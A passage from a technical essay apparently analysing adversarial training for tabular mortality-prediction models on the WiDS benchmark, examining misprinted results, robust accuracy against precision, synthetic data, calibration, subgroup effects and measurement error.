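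Gains on the benchmark's other datasets were often much larger. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 8.9% to 56.7% on phishing addresses, and RLN's from zero to 63.0% on loans. The WiDS networks had less room to improve because the attack did less damage to them after standard training. Four of the five, when attacked, still flagged between 46% and 64% of the deaths.

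The choice of network matters about as much as the choice of training. STG with standard training keeps 63.8% of deaths flagged, 1.3 percentage points less than TabTransformer with adversarial training. A developer could therefore get most of the same protection without adversarial training by switching from a standard TabTransformer to STG.

That comparison depends on STG's robust accuracy after standard training, which the benchmark's main table misprints as 50.3%. The same paper's appendix and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* both give 63.8%. The 50.3% is VIME's figure, from the next column, and was probably copied across by mistake. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy), the conference version of the paper, has the same error. With the wrong figure, adversarial training appears to lower STG's robust accuracy by about 5 points, when the real drop is almost 19.

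Both versions also state that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in every case, but their table contradicts this even with the misprint. STG's robust accuracy fell on WiDS, and on the loan data it fell from 53.6% to 12.1%.

### Why TabNet's gain isn't protection

TabNet's rise from 5.3% to 58.4% is the largest on WiDS. But the adversarially trained network has an overall accuracy of 10.4%, a precision of 9.0% and a Matthews correlation of 0.003, where guessing scores about 0. Applied to 1,000 patients, of whom 90 die, its results look roughly like this:

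| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 895 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 15 |

The network flags 984 of the 1,000 patients. No hospital could use it as an alarm.

The benchmark's main table and robustness appendix give this network's recall as 98.4%, but the appendix on clean performance gives 75.0%. The 75.0% is an error, because it is inconsistent with the published accuracy of 10.4%. With a recall of 75.0% and a precision of 9.0%, the network would flag 750 patients and leave about 228 survivors unflagged, for an accuracy of about 30%. A recall of 98.4% gives the counts above and the published accuracy.

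If a hospital ignored the records and flagged 58.4% of its patients at random, its robust accuracy would be 58.4%, the same as TabNet's, because no change to a record could affect who was flagged. Random flagging would also raise fewer false alarms, about 530 per 1,000 patients compared with TabNet's 895.

The network flags almost everyone, yet the attack still reverses its decision for about 36 of the 89 deaths it flags. This is probably because most patients' scores lie just above the threshold, where a small change is enough to push them below it. The network can still rank patients, with an AUC of 0.835, so a higher threshold would make it usable again. But raising the threshold could only lower its robust accuracy, because every patient would then be closer to losing the flag or would have lost it already.

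Simonetto and colleagues tuned the networks to maximise AUC, which doesn't penalise a network for giving nearly every patient a predicted probability above 50%. They checked for collapsed models but defined collapse as a Matthews correlation of 0, so TabNet, at 0.003, didn't count. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports the rise in recall from 79.7% to 98.4% as an improvement in clean accuracy.

### Reading robust accuracy beside precision

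A milder version of the same problem can affect any comparison of robust accuracy, because changing the threshold changes the robust accuracy even if the model stays the same. For example, another patient who died might have a score of 0.6 under patient D's logistic regression, a risk of 65%. The worst change within an L-infinity budget of 0.25 lowers the score by 0.45 and the risk to 54%. The patient stays flagged if the threshold is 50%, but the same attack removes the flag if it is 60%.

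Robust accuracy on one class should therefore never stand alone. Precision is the simplest figure to put beside it, because together with recall and the death rate it shows how many patients a model flags:

$$\text{share flagged}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{death rate}}{\text{precision}}.$$

With adversarial training, the share of patients that TabTransformer flags rises from about 24% to 26%, so extra flags can explain only a small part of its 19-point gain. STG's share falls from about 27% to 15%, so some of its apparent loss of robustness must come from flagging far fewer patients. A fair test would compare the versions with and without adversarial training at thresholds that flag the same number of patients.

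The benchmark's correlations fit this explanation. Across the WiDS models, the correlation between clean recall and robust accuracy was 0.03 after standard training and 0.79 after adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues take this as a sign that clean performance and robustness are aligned after adversarial training. But they measure clean performance on WiDS by recall among the patients who died, which rises whenever a model flags more people.

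### Adding synthetic patients

Adding artificial images to the training data often improves the results of adversarial training on images. Simonetto and colleagues tried the same with tables, using six methods. Five use a generator, a model that learns the patterns in real records and produces new ones (WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE). The sixth, Cutmix, creates a record without a trained model by combining a random half of one patient's features with the remaining half from another patient with the same outcome.

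They generated a hundred synthetic records for every real one, or about 9 million for WiDS. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic records, and in the adversarial version, they attacked half of the real records and half of the synthetic ones. They tested only on real records.

The next table gives robust accuracy under CAA for the adversarially trained networks, with precision on unaltered records in brackets. Both are percentages.

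| Synthetic data | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 (27.2) | 66.6 (26.8) | 52.1 (29.1) | 45.2 (38.1) |
| Cutmix | 50.8 (35.8) | 59.9 (30.7) | 43.5 (37.4) | 41.2 (38.0) |
| TableGAN | 62.2 (27.7) | 66.1 (27.3) | 42.3 (38.8) | 56.6 (30.2) |
| WGAN | 65.2 (26.4) | 67.6 (24.9) | 60.6 (25.9) | 46.4 (33.4) |
| TVAE | 66.7 (26.4) | 71.1 (23.7) | 61.8 (25.6) | 59.8 (27.1) |
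| GOGGLE | 67.5 (26.1) | 69.1 (25.6) | 59.2 (26.8) | 66.0 (21.8) |
| CTGAN | 68.1 (24.9) | 100 (9.0) | 100 (9.0) | 73.8 (19.3) |

The two networks that scored 100% flag every patient, and their AUCs of 0.425 and 0.482 are no better than guessing. TabNet, which is not in the table, flagged every patient after adversarial training with each of the six methods. With Cutmix, the attack still removed the flag from 63% of the patients who died.

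Among the remaining networks, STG with CTGAN has the highest figure, 73.8%. It flags about 40% of all patients, and four in five of its alarms are false.

Within each column, robust accuracy rises as precision falls, with only two small exceptions, so much of the difference between the six methods may come from how many patients the networks flag. For example, VIME's clean recall is 72.1% both with TVAE and without synthetic data. With TVAE, it keeps about 9 more of every 90 deaths flagged under attack, but it also raises about 31 more false alarms per 1,000 patients when there is no attack.

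The table also allows a comparison of adversarial and standard training at similar precision, though only a rough one, because the runs in each pair differ in their training data as well as in the attack. RLN's robust accuracy is 60.9% with standard training, at a precision of 27.4%, and 66.1% with adversarial training and TableGAN, at 27.3%, so about 5 points of its improvement don't depend on extra flags. STG's robust accuracy is lower with adversarial training and TVAE (59.8%, at a precision of 27.1%) than with standard training (63.8%, at 26.0%).

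Synthetic data without adversarial training did little to improve robustness on WiDS. Five of the six methods made TabTransformer less robust, and the sixth, TVAE, improved its robustness by only 3 points. TabNet trained with WGAN data flagged 78.6% of deaths before the attack and none after it.

The benchmark's general recommendations don't hold for the WiDS patients. Cutmix lowered robust accuracy for all four networks in the table, although Simonetto and colleagues name it the best method for robustness because it came first most often across their datasets. CTGAN, which they recommend for clean performance, produced the two networks that rank patients no better than chance.

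### Larger budgets and longer attacks

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* repeats the WiDS attack in its appendix with budgets other than 0.5. All the networks in this table had standard training.

| Network | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 61.9 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 2.6 |
| RLN | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| VIME | 61.4 | 50.3 | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| STG | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.2 | 7.8 |
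| TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

STG does best at every budget up to 1. At a budget of 1, it flags half of the deaths, while TabTransformer flags fewer than a quarter. At a budget of 5, every network flags less than a tenth.

How much a budget of 5 lets the attacker change depends on how the features are scaled. A code example in the conference version scales the numerical features of the loan data by their minimum and maximum, so it is more likely that the WiDS features also run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the attacker can move 25 features across their whole ranges at once. A dying patient's record could then look much like a survivor's, and failing to flag it would be weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

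For adversarially trained networks, the benchmark shows the WiDS results at larger budgets only as curves, without printed values. Its text gives one example from the phishing data, in which TabNet, adversarially trained without synthetic data, still flagged 91.8% of phishing addresses at a budget of 0.5 but none at a budget of 5. Protection at one budget therefore can't be assumed to hold at a budget ten times larger.

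Giving the attacker more computing time made much less difference than giving it a larger perturbation budget. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the number of gradient steps from 10 to 100, the largest drop in robust accuracy on any dataset was 3.5 points, for TabNet on WiDS. More generations of genetic search didn't lower any of the WiDS results. This makes it less likely that the standard networks' scores are high only because the attack stopped too early.

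The scores after adversarial training are less reliable, because Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed around a particular defence. In image research, many defences looked strong until someone tested them with an adaptive attack. Adversarial training has held up better than the alternatives there, but its WiDS scores are still upper limits on its robustness.

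Ignoring the domain constraints would have hidden most of the effect of adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues also ran an attack that ignored the relations between features. Under this attack, TabTransformer's robust accuracy was 74.6% after standard training and 76.7% after adversarial training, a difference of 2 points, compared with 19 points under CAA. TabNet with standard training had a robust accuracy of 73.1% under this attack and 5.3% under CAA. Most of the altered records probably broke a rule and so counted as failed attacks.

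### Other clinical tests

The benchmark has a public leaderboard that accepts new models, so later entries may do better on WiDS than these 2024 networks. A result from a different clinical dataset would be more useful than another WiDS result, if it included the attack, the budget, the list of mutable features, and a baseline that differs only in its training.

*Adversarial Robust Federated Learning for Secure Mortality Risk Prediction* (May 2026) applies adversarial training to much the same task as the WiDS experiment. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own patients and shares only the model updates, so no patient record leaves the hospital. The study divided patients from two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, among simulated hospitals, each of which ran its own min-max training.

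The abstract claims superior predictive performance and adversarial robustness, but it gives no robust accuracy, precision, perturbation budget, mutable features or baseline. Without a budget, "robust" could refer to a lactate change of 0.1 mmol/L or of 5 mmol/L. A model that flags most patients could also look robust, as TabNet did, and ruling this out would require the precision. The materials list includes a PGD attack script, so PGD was probably used for testing as well as training. A plain PGD attack can miss most of the harmful records on tabular data, so a high score against it would be weak evidence of robustness.

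The choice of baseline also matters because two unusual parts of the model could each change how strongly it reacts to a small change in a laboratory value. One is an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each feature and is used to adjust to differences between hospitals. The other is a software library that adds random noise during training to protect privacy. A comparison with an ordinary federated model would mix the effects of these parts with that of adversarial training. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, the baseline would need the same attention mechanism and noise, with only the attacked records removed.

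The study's introduction also lists poisoning as a threat to federated learning. A dishonest hospital could send corrupted updates and damage the shared model. Min-max training on patient records isn't designed to stop this.

The 2026 Parkinson's study by Muhammad and colleagues tests poisoning and label leakage, in which information about the diagnosis gets into the features. It does not test bounded evasion, although its title includes "adversarially robust". It used records from 1,084 participants. Before the attacks, the random forest was 85% accurate and the decision tree 82%. Muhammad and colleagues also found that the attacks worsened disparities between groups of different age, sex and race.

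These are real dangers for a clinical model, but the results can't be compared with the WiDS figures because they don't come from a bounded attack. The study examines a preprocessing step that reduces bias in the data, rather than adversarial training. In its table of earlier work, the Parkinson's study lists a 2023 random forest with adversarial training for the same disease. The entry gives an accuracy of 83.9% and mentions "robustness against attacks", but includes no figure for robustness.

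## What adversarial training costs in predictive performance

On the WiDS data, adversarial training made four of the five networks slightly worse at ranking patients from unaltered records, with AUC losses of 0.001 to 0.007. A model can also perform worse in other ways, such as by flagging too many or too few patients, predicting risks that don't match the observed death rates, or serving some groups of patients worse than others.

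Adversarial training can make a model's predicted risks less accurate without changing its AUC. In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients have a lactate one standard deviation below average, and 4% of them die. The other half have a lactate one standard deviation above average, and 14% of them die. A logistic regression with standard training predicts each group's true risk. After adversarial training with a budget of 0.25, it predicts 7.9% and 9.7%. It still ranks the two groups correctly, so its AUC is unchanged. But a hospital that flags every patient above 10% would go from flagging half of its patients to flagging none, and clinicians would see a predicted risk of 9.7% for patients whose true risk is 14%.

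### Ranking

| Network | AUC, standard training | AUC, adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 0.874 | 0.869 | −0.005 |
| RLN | 0.869 | 0.867 | −0.002 |
| VIME | 0.865 | 0.858 | −0.007 |
| STG | 0.866 | 0.865 | −0.001 |
| TabNet | 0.870 | 0.835 | −0.035 |

With a loss of 0.005, TabTransformer wrongly orders 5 more of every 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. TabNet wrongly orders 35 more.

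Simonetto and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the AUCs or for the difference between the two versions of each network. If the test set had 20,000 patients, 1,800 of whom died, sampling error alone would give each AUC a margin of about ±0.011. Both versions are tested on the same patients, so much of that error cancels out in the difference, but a drop of 0.001 or 0.002 could still easily be due to chance.

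The benchmark's runs with synthetic patients make it more likely that the loss is real. Excluding TabNet and the CTGAN runs in which RLN and VIME failed to learn, the benchmark has 22 pairs of networks that used the same synthetic data and differed only in adversarial training. The AUC was lower with adversarial training in all 22 pairs, by 0.002 to 0.020. The average loss was 0.011, about three times the average for the same four networks without synthetic data. TabNet's AUC rose in three of its six pairs and fell in the other three, so its drop of 0.035 may partly reflect one unlucky training run.

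Switching from XGBoost to a neural network can reduce AUC more than adversarial training does. On WiDS, XGBoost has an AUC of 0.887 after standard training, 0.013 higher than TabTransformer, the best of the networks, although Simonetto and colleagues describe their networks as on par with XGBoost. Training TabTransformer adversarially would lower its AUC by another 0.005, so almost three quarters of the total loss would come from switching from XGBoost. A hospital might still accept this loss, since XGBoost missed most deaths under attack. Trees with robust splits might keep more of XGBoost's lead, but the benchmark has no WiDS results for them.

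In medical imaging, the loss in performance from adversarial training has varied widely. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports an AUC loss of 0.006 on kidney-cancer slides. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022), one network's accuracy on retinal scans fell from 95% to 63%. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) reports clear AUC losses on small datasets and a smaller gap with 191,027 chest X-rays. When the network normalised altered and unaltered images separately, AUC did not differ significantly from that of standard training.

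### The decision at a threshold

The next table converts the published recall and precision into counts per 1,000 patients, of whom 90 die. It omits TabNet, which flagged almost every patient after adversarial training.

| Network | Missed deaths, standard | Missed deaths, adversarial | False alarms, standard | False alarms, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 22 | 20 | 169 | 186 |
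| RLN | 20 | 20 | 185 | 191 |
| VIME | 25 | 25 | 153 | 158 |
| STG | 20 | 34 | 199 | 92 |

After adversarial training, VIME misses as many deaths as before and raises five more false alarms, which reflects a small loss in its ability to rank patients by risk. TabTransformer catches one or two more deaths but raises 17 more false alarms.

Adversarial training changed STG's other metrics far more than its AUC. Recall fell from 0.776 to 0.627, while precision rose from 0.260 to 0.381. The network also improved by accuracy, which rose from 0.782 to 0.875, and by Matthews correlation, which rose from 0.361 to 0.424. But accuracy rose because STG flags fewer patients after adversarial training, and most patients in this population survive. Flagging nobody would give an even higher accuracy of 91%, so the gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that the network got better.

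STG avoids about eight false alarms for every extra death it misses. Whether that is a good trade depends on what clinicians do when the model flags a patient, as with the sepsis model for newborns.

The change in STG is a threshold shift, since the AUC barely moved. A rough calculation supports this reading. If scores for patients who died and patients who survived follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.866 determines the recall for any number of false alarms. Raising the standard network's threshold until it gave 92 false alarms would lower its recall to about 61%, close to the adversarially trained network's 62.7%. Lowering the adversarially trained network's threshold until it gave 199 false alarms would bring its recall back to about 78%.

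Resetting the threshold could therefore make STG flag nearly all the deaths it had stopped flagging, but it would also bring back the false alarms. The developer would have to choose the new threshold using patients outside the test set, or the result would look better than it is. Robust accuracy would also rise with the number of flags.

Changing the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it would not recover the 0.007 that VIME lost. It also might not flag the same people as before, because two networks with equal AUCs can rank individual patients quite differently. One may rank the highest-risk patients more accurately, while the other does better in the middle of the risk range. A new threshold also leaves the predicted risks unchanged, including any that are wrong.

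### Calibration

When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% risk of death, about 20 in every 100 of them die. Neither WiDS paper reports calibration, and there seems to be no direct evidence of how PGD training affects it on other clinical tables.

If a calibrated model flags patients whose predicted risk of death is above 50%, more than half of those it flags should die. The WiDS networks have a published precision of only 26% to 30% after standard training. Either their threshold, which Simonetto and colleagues do not state, is well below 50%, or the networks overstate the risk even before adversarial training. Developers often cause such an overstatement deliberately by weighting deaths more heavily than survivals during training. If adversarial training changed the size of this overstatement, it could have produced STG's threshold shift with almost no effect on how the model ranks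 patients. The predicted risks may even have become more accurate.

The nearest measurements come from photographs. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. It reports expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability a network gives to its answer and how often answers given that probability are right.

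| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 3.9% | 10.8% |

Adversarial training made calibration slightly worse on clean images and much better on images with corruptions such as noise or blur. The paper attributes the small loss on clean images to its small perturbation budgets. Rescaling the networks' scores by a constant fitted on clean images further lowered calibration error on corrupted images, to 5.8% for L2 training and 6.5% for L-infinity training.

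These figures give little information about rare outcomes. A model that gave every intensive-care patient a 9% risk would have a calibration error near zero but would be useless. A hospital would need to compare predicted and observed death rates at several levels of risk.

Recalibration can also undo some of the robustness gained from adversarial training. In the lactate example, the hospital could replace predicted risks of 7.9% and 9.7% with 4% and 14%. Because the model has only one feature, this restores the model that standard training produced. An error of 0.25 standard deviations in lactate would then lower a predicted risk from 14% to 12%, instead of from 9.7% to 9.5%. If the hospital converts its threshold in the same way, the flags stay as robust as they were, but the risk that clinicians see becomes more sensitive to errors again.

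### Patient subgroups

Adversarial training makes a model rely more on age and other immutable features, so the model could miss more deaths among younger patients while its overall recall stays the same. Nobody seems to have tested this on clinical tables with PGD training. The WiDS benchmark gives no results by age, sex or ethnicity.

The closest experiment is in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026), which used 45,222 records from the Adult dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was not an input to the models, but Rivas and Frank used it to compare results for men and women and, in some runs, to constrain the training. The attack could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, but no categorical ones. A sensible perturbation set for clinical data would keep age fixed.

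The table gives their results on unaltered records, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (the share of high earners the model flags) and the share of other people it leaves unflagged. The gap is men's recall minus women's, shown with its standard deviation across the runs.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy (%) | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Standard | 76.5 | 12.2 ± 4.8 |
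| Logistic regression | Adversarial | 74.0 | 17.3 ± 4.3 |
| Neural network | Standard | 78.3 | 8.0 ± 4.6 |
| Neural network | Adversarial | 77.5 | 8.7 ± 4.9 |

The logistic regression lost 2.4 points of balanced accuracy, and its recall gap widened by 5 points. A mortality model with such a gap would identify a larger share of the deaths among men than among women. The gap varied by almost 5 points from run to run, so three runs are weak evidence that adversarial training widened it. The neural network's gap hardly changed.

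The training attack also could not reach its stated budget of 0.3. It took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10. Training on the full budget might have had a larger effect on both accuracy and the gap.

Rivas and Frank also compared the shares of men and women whom each model predicted to be high earners. For the logistic regression with standard training, an attack widened the gap between these shares from 19 to 24 percentage points. After adversarial training, the gap was 18 points without an attack and 19 with one. Adversarial training therefore mostly prevented the attack from widening the gap, but only slightly reduced the gap that existed without an attack.

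They then added a constraint that limits the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. At one intermediate setting, the constraint halved the difference in shares but lowered the logistic regression's balanced accuracy on unaltered records to 69.1%. Men's recall fell by almost 16 points and women's rose by less than 5, which changed the recall gap from 17 points in favour of men to 3 points in favour of women. If death rates differ between two groups of patients, a hospital that forced their predicted risks together could miss more deaths in the group with the higher rate.

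Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Session recurrence in intradialytic hypotension prediction*, report that "adversarial training" reduced differences between blood-pressure groups in a model that predicts sudden drops in blood pressure during dialysis. They trained a second network to predict from the main model's internal values whether a drop was a repeat within the same session, and trained the main model to make that prediction harder. This technique does not alter patient records, so the result is not direct evidence of how training with bounded perturbations affects subgroups.

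### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The losses on WiDS could come from the way the networks were trained, or no method could have avoided them. Han and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues for the finding that adversarial training rarely gives a model that is both accurate and robust. The argument that the two must conflict needs three premises:

1. Some mutable features are each weakly related to the outcome, and a model that combines them predicts well.
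2. The attacker can change those features enough to hide or reverse the relation, so a robust model has to rely on them less.
3. No other feature contains the same information, so relying on them less makes predictions on unaltered records worse.

All three hold in an invented table with equal numbers of deaths and survivors. The table has 100 independent laboratory values, each on average 0.2 standard deviations above normal in patients who died and 0.2 below normal in survivors, and one immutable yes-or-no feature that matches the outcome in 80% of patients. A model that averages the laboratory values classifies 98% of patients correctly. An attacker who can move every value by 0.4 standard deviations can make a typical patient who died look like a typical survivor, and vice versa, which reduces the model's accuracy to 2%. A model that uses only the immutable feature is right for 80% of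 patients with or without the attack. No model can do better under attack, because moving each value by just 0.2 can make the laboratory values of the two groups indistinguishable.

The result depends considerably on the choice of norm. Moving 100 values by 0.4 each is an L2 distance of 4. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could move all 100 values by only 0.05 each, and the averaging model would still be right for 93% of patients. There would be much less to gain from ignoring the laboratory values, which may partly explain why the AUC losses on WiDS were small.

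A second argument divides the errors under attack into patients whom the model already misclassifies and patients whom it classifies correctly until the attack. Adversarial training minimises a loss that covers both, so it can produce more errors of the first kind in exchange for fewer of the second. This shows how predictive performance without an attack can fall, but doesn't prove that it must. For TabTransformer on WiDS, adversarial training reduced both kinds of error among the patients who died, though false alarms rose.

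Linear regression allows an exact answer. Take one standardised feature with a true weight of β and normally distributed noise with variance σ². A model with weight w has a mean squared error of s² = (β − w)² + σ² on unaltered records. The attacker can increase the size of every error by ε|w|, which makes the mean squared error under attack

$$s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon|w|\,s+\varepsilon^2w^2.$$

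The clean error is lowest at w = β. Its curve is almost flat near that point, so reducing the weight slightly barely raises the clean error but immediately lowers the error under attack. The weight that minimizes the error under attack is therefore smaller than β for any budget above zero. With β = 0.5, σ² = 0.75 and ε = 0.25, adversarial training lowers the weight to 0.32, which raises the clean error from 0.750 to 0.782 and reduces the error under attack from 0.938 to 0.902.

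When the perturbation budget is small, the loss in predictive performance on unperturbed data grows with the square of the budget, so halving the budget cuts the loss to about a quarter. This calculation assumes unlimited data. In a small study, smaller weights can reduce overfitting, which may offset the loss.

The main reply to the argument rejects the second premise. Suppose every patient who died differs from every survivor by more than twice the budget. Then the perturbation sets around deaths and survivors never overlap. A model that flags every record in the sets around deaths, and none in the sets around survivors, is right about every patient, attacked or not. In such data, a loss of accuracy must come from the training method, the type of model or a shortage of data. The X-ray networks of Han and colleagues fit this reply, because more data and separate normalisation closed the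 gap.

In a clinical table, however, patients who died can be far from those who survived simply because the table has many features. Two random records with 186 independent, standardised features are about √(2 × 186) ≈ 19 apart in L2 distance, while a perturbation budget of 0.5 can make two records overlap only if they are within 1 of each other. Real features are correlated, which brings records closer together, but many patients who died could still be more than 1 away from every survivor. The distances would be just as large if the outcomes had been assigned at random. A model could therefore classify every training patient correctly by drawing a separate region around each one, without learning anything that helps it predict outcomes for new patients.

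The reply works only if a patient's values determine the outcome, which they don't in intensive care. If patient D's logistic regression describes the true risks, 57% of patients with the same values die and 43% survive, and no model can tell them apart. The second premise of the original argument then holds wherever the true risk changes within the perturbation set, and some loss is unavoidable if no other feature makes up for it.

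How much adversarial training reduces accuracy depends on how close patients' risks are to the decision threshold. Patient D's perturbation set included a group with slightly better values and a risk of 46%. At a threshold of 50%, a model that can tell the two groups apart flags only D's group and makes 888 errors among 1,000 patients from each group. A model that must treat both groups alike makes the fewest errors by flagging everyone, but still makes 972. For two groups with risks of 5% and 8%, treating them alike changes no decision, because neither group would be flagged anyway. However, the model could no longer rank one group above the other and would give at least one of them the wrong risk.

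## Whether the protection extends to measurement error, data-entry mistakes and new hospitals

Adversarial training prepares a model for the most harmful change to its inputs within a set limit. Calibration errors and data-entry mistakes also change clinical values, but they aren't chosen to do the most harm. Whether the training helps against them depends on how large they are and whether they shift every patient's predicted risk in the same direction.

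### Worst-case, random and systematic error

Patient D has a score of 0.28 and loses the flag if the score falls below 0. With an L-infinity budget of 0.25, the worst change lowers the score by 0.45, which is enough to remove the flag.

If lactate, creatinine and systolic pressure instead each have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.25, the errors partly cancel, and the score typically moves up or down by 0.25 × √(0.9² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.28. Patient D would then lose the flag in about 16% of repeated measurements, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

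A systematic error affects every patient alike. If a laboratory's creatinine results are all 0.3 mg/dL (0.25 standard deviations) too low, every score falls by 0.125. Patient D's predicted risk drops from 57% to 54%, and the patient is still flagged.

The gap between the worst case and random error widens as a table gains features. In a model with 100 mutable features, each with a weight of 0.1, the worst change moves the score by 0.25 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5, but random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically move it by only 0.25. A developer who wants protection from random error would therefore be training against a shift ten times as large as the typical one.

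The perturbation set may leave out most random errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, only about a third of patient D's randomly altered records have all three values within 0.25 of the original. Under an L2 budget of 0.5 over 186 features, as in the WiDS benchmark, typical random error stays within the set only if its standard deviation is below about 0.04 per feature. Most records outside the set do little harm, because a random change rarely points in the direction that worsens the prediction most.

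A systematic error also harms a model differently from an attack. The attack in adversarial training lowers the scores of patients who died and raises those of survivors, which worsens the ranking. The creatinine offset lowers every patient's score by 0.125, so in a logistic regression the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the model flags fewer patients.

### Which errors fit inside a small perturbation set

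The next table applies six kinds of error to patient D. The sizes of the first two are illustrative.

| Error | Example | Change (standard deviations) | Predicted risk | Within 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay imprecision | Lactate of 5.0 measured as 4.8 | 0.1 | 55% | yes |
| Calibration offset | Creatinine of 2.5 measured as 2.2 | 0.25 | 54% | just |
| Missing value | No lactate, average of 2.6 filled in | 1.2 | 31% | no |
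| Misplaced decimal | Lactate of 5.0 entered as 0.5 | 2.25 | 15% | no |
| Wrong patient | Lactate of 1.0 and creatinine of 0.8 | 2.0 and 1.4 | 10% | no |
| Unit mistake | Creatinine of 221 µmol/L read as 221 mg/dL | 182 | almost 100% | no |

The perturbation set contains only the two smallest errors, and neither removes the flag. Laboratory error limits are meant to control errors of this size. The training records also contain ordinary imprecision, so standard training has in effect already fitted the model to slightly wrong values. Extra protection is useful mainly where errors are larger than those in the training data.

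A creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL is 221 µmol/L, because the two units differ by a factor of about 88. If 221 were entered as mg/dL, the model would flag almost anyone. The reverse mistake is more dangerous for patient D. If software takes 2.5 to be in µmol/L and converts it, the model receives 0.03 mg/dL and the predicted risk falls to 32%.

A budget large enough to include the misplaced decimal would allow any lactate from 0.5 to 9.5 mmol/L, so the model could barely use lactate. A sample from the wrong patient is worse, because the values are real but belong to someone whose outcome may be different.

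Some protection extends beyond the perturbation set. If adversarial training lowers the weight of lactate from 0.9 to 0.7, every lactate error has less effect on the score, whatever its size. The misplaced decimal would then lower the score by 1.6 instead of 2.0, still far more than enough to remove the flag.

The effect of these errors depends on their frequency as well as their size, and the WiDS papers don't estimate how often any of them occurs. A data-entry mistake in one record per thousand can change at most one flag per thousand, so it would barely affect a model's accuracy, even if it was serious for that patient. Measurement imprecision affects every record but changes the flag only for patients whose scores are near the threshold.

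### Training on one kind of change and facing another

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training a model on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, protects it against realistic ones. None of their seven datasets is clinical, but a hospital that trains a model with PGD faces the same question when its data contain real errors.

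For text, the unrealistic attack misspelt words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD without domain constraints, and the realistic one, FENCE, kept related features consistent. For malware, the realistic attack altered working Windows programs and checked that they still ran. The table gives the percentage of realistically attacked examples that each model classified correctly.

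| Dataset | Standard training | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnets, gave partial protection for text and did almost nothing for malware. Generating up to four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help with text or malware. Obeying some domain constraints didn't help either. Training the malware detector on examples from MOEVA, the genetic search, gave 75.8%, slightly below standard training.

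The botnet data look most like a clinical table because they consist of numerical features linked by rules. Adversarial training with PGD protected the detectors even though none of the altered records obeyed those rules. The perfect scores need some caution because a detector that called all traffic malicious would also score 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues report AUC for these models but not precision. The Rbot detector had an AUC of only 0.635, so it could barely separate malicious from normal traffic in the first place.

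They explain the differences by comparing the changes the two attacks made. The cosine similarity between two changes is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.88 to 0.97 for the botnet data but only 0.39 for malware, where the realistic attack also moved the files much further. In the text data, the directions were similar, but the misspelt examples covered a narrower range than the synonyms did.

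The same comparison is discouraging for patient D. PGD changes three values by 0.25 each, an L2 distance of 0.43. The misplaced decimal changes only lactate. That change has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to the PGD change and is five times as large. The sample from the wrong patient is closer in direction, at 0.80, but the change is almost six times as large as PGD's. The unit mistake in the table raises the risk, so it points away from the attack.

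### Moving a model to another hospital

A model can also fail when every input value is correct. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, developed a widely used sepsis model on data from 2013 to 2015. According to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, the model performed worse than expected at Michigan Medicine on data from 2018 and 2019 and raised many false alarms.

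Adversarial training should help at a new hospital that differs from the old one only in its calibration, by at most 0.25 standard deviations per value. Each of the new hospital's records would lie in the perturbation set of the record that the old laboratory would have produced, so the worst-case loss would be an upper limit on the loss at the new hospital. But a new hospital also treats different people, whose records are not slightly altered versions of the old patients' records, so this limit may not hold.

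Distributionally robust optimisation deals with changes in the whole population. It minimises the average loss on the worst population within some distance of the training population, P₀:

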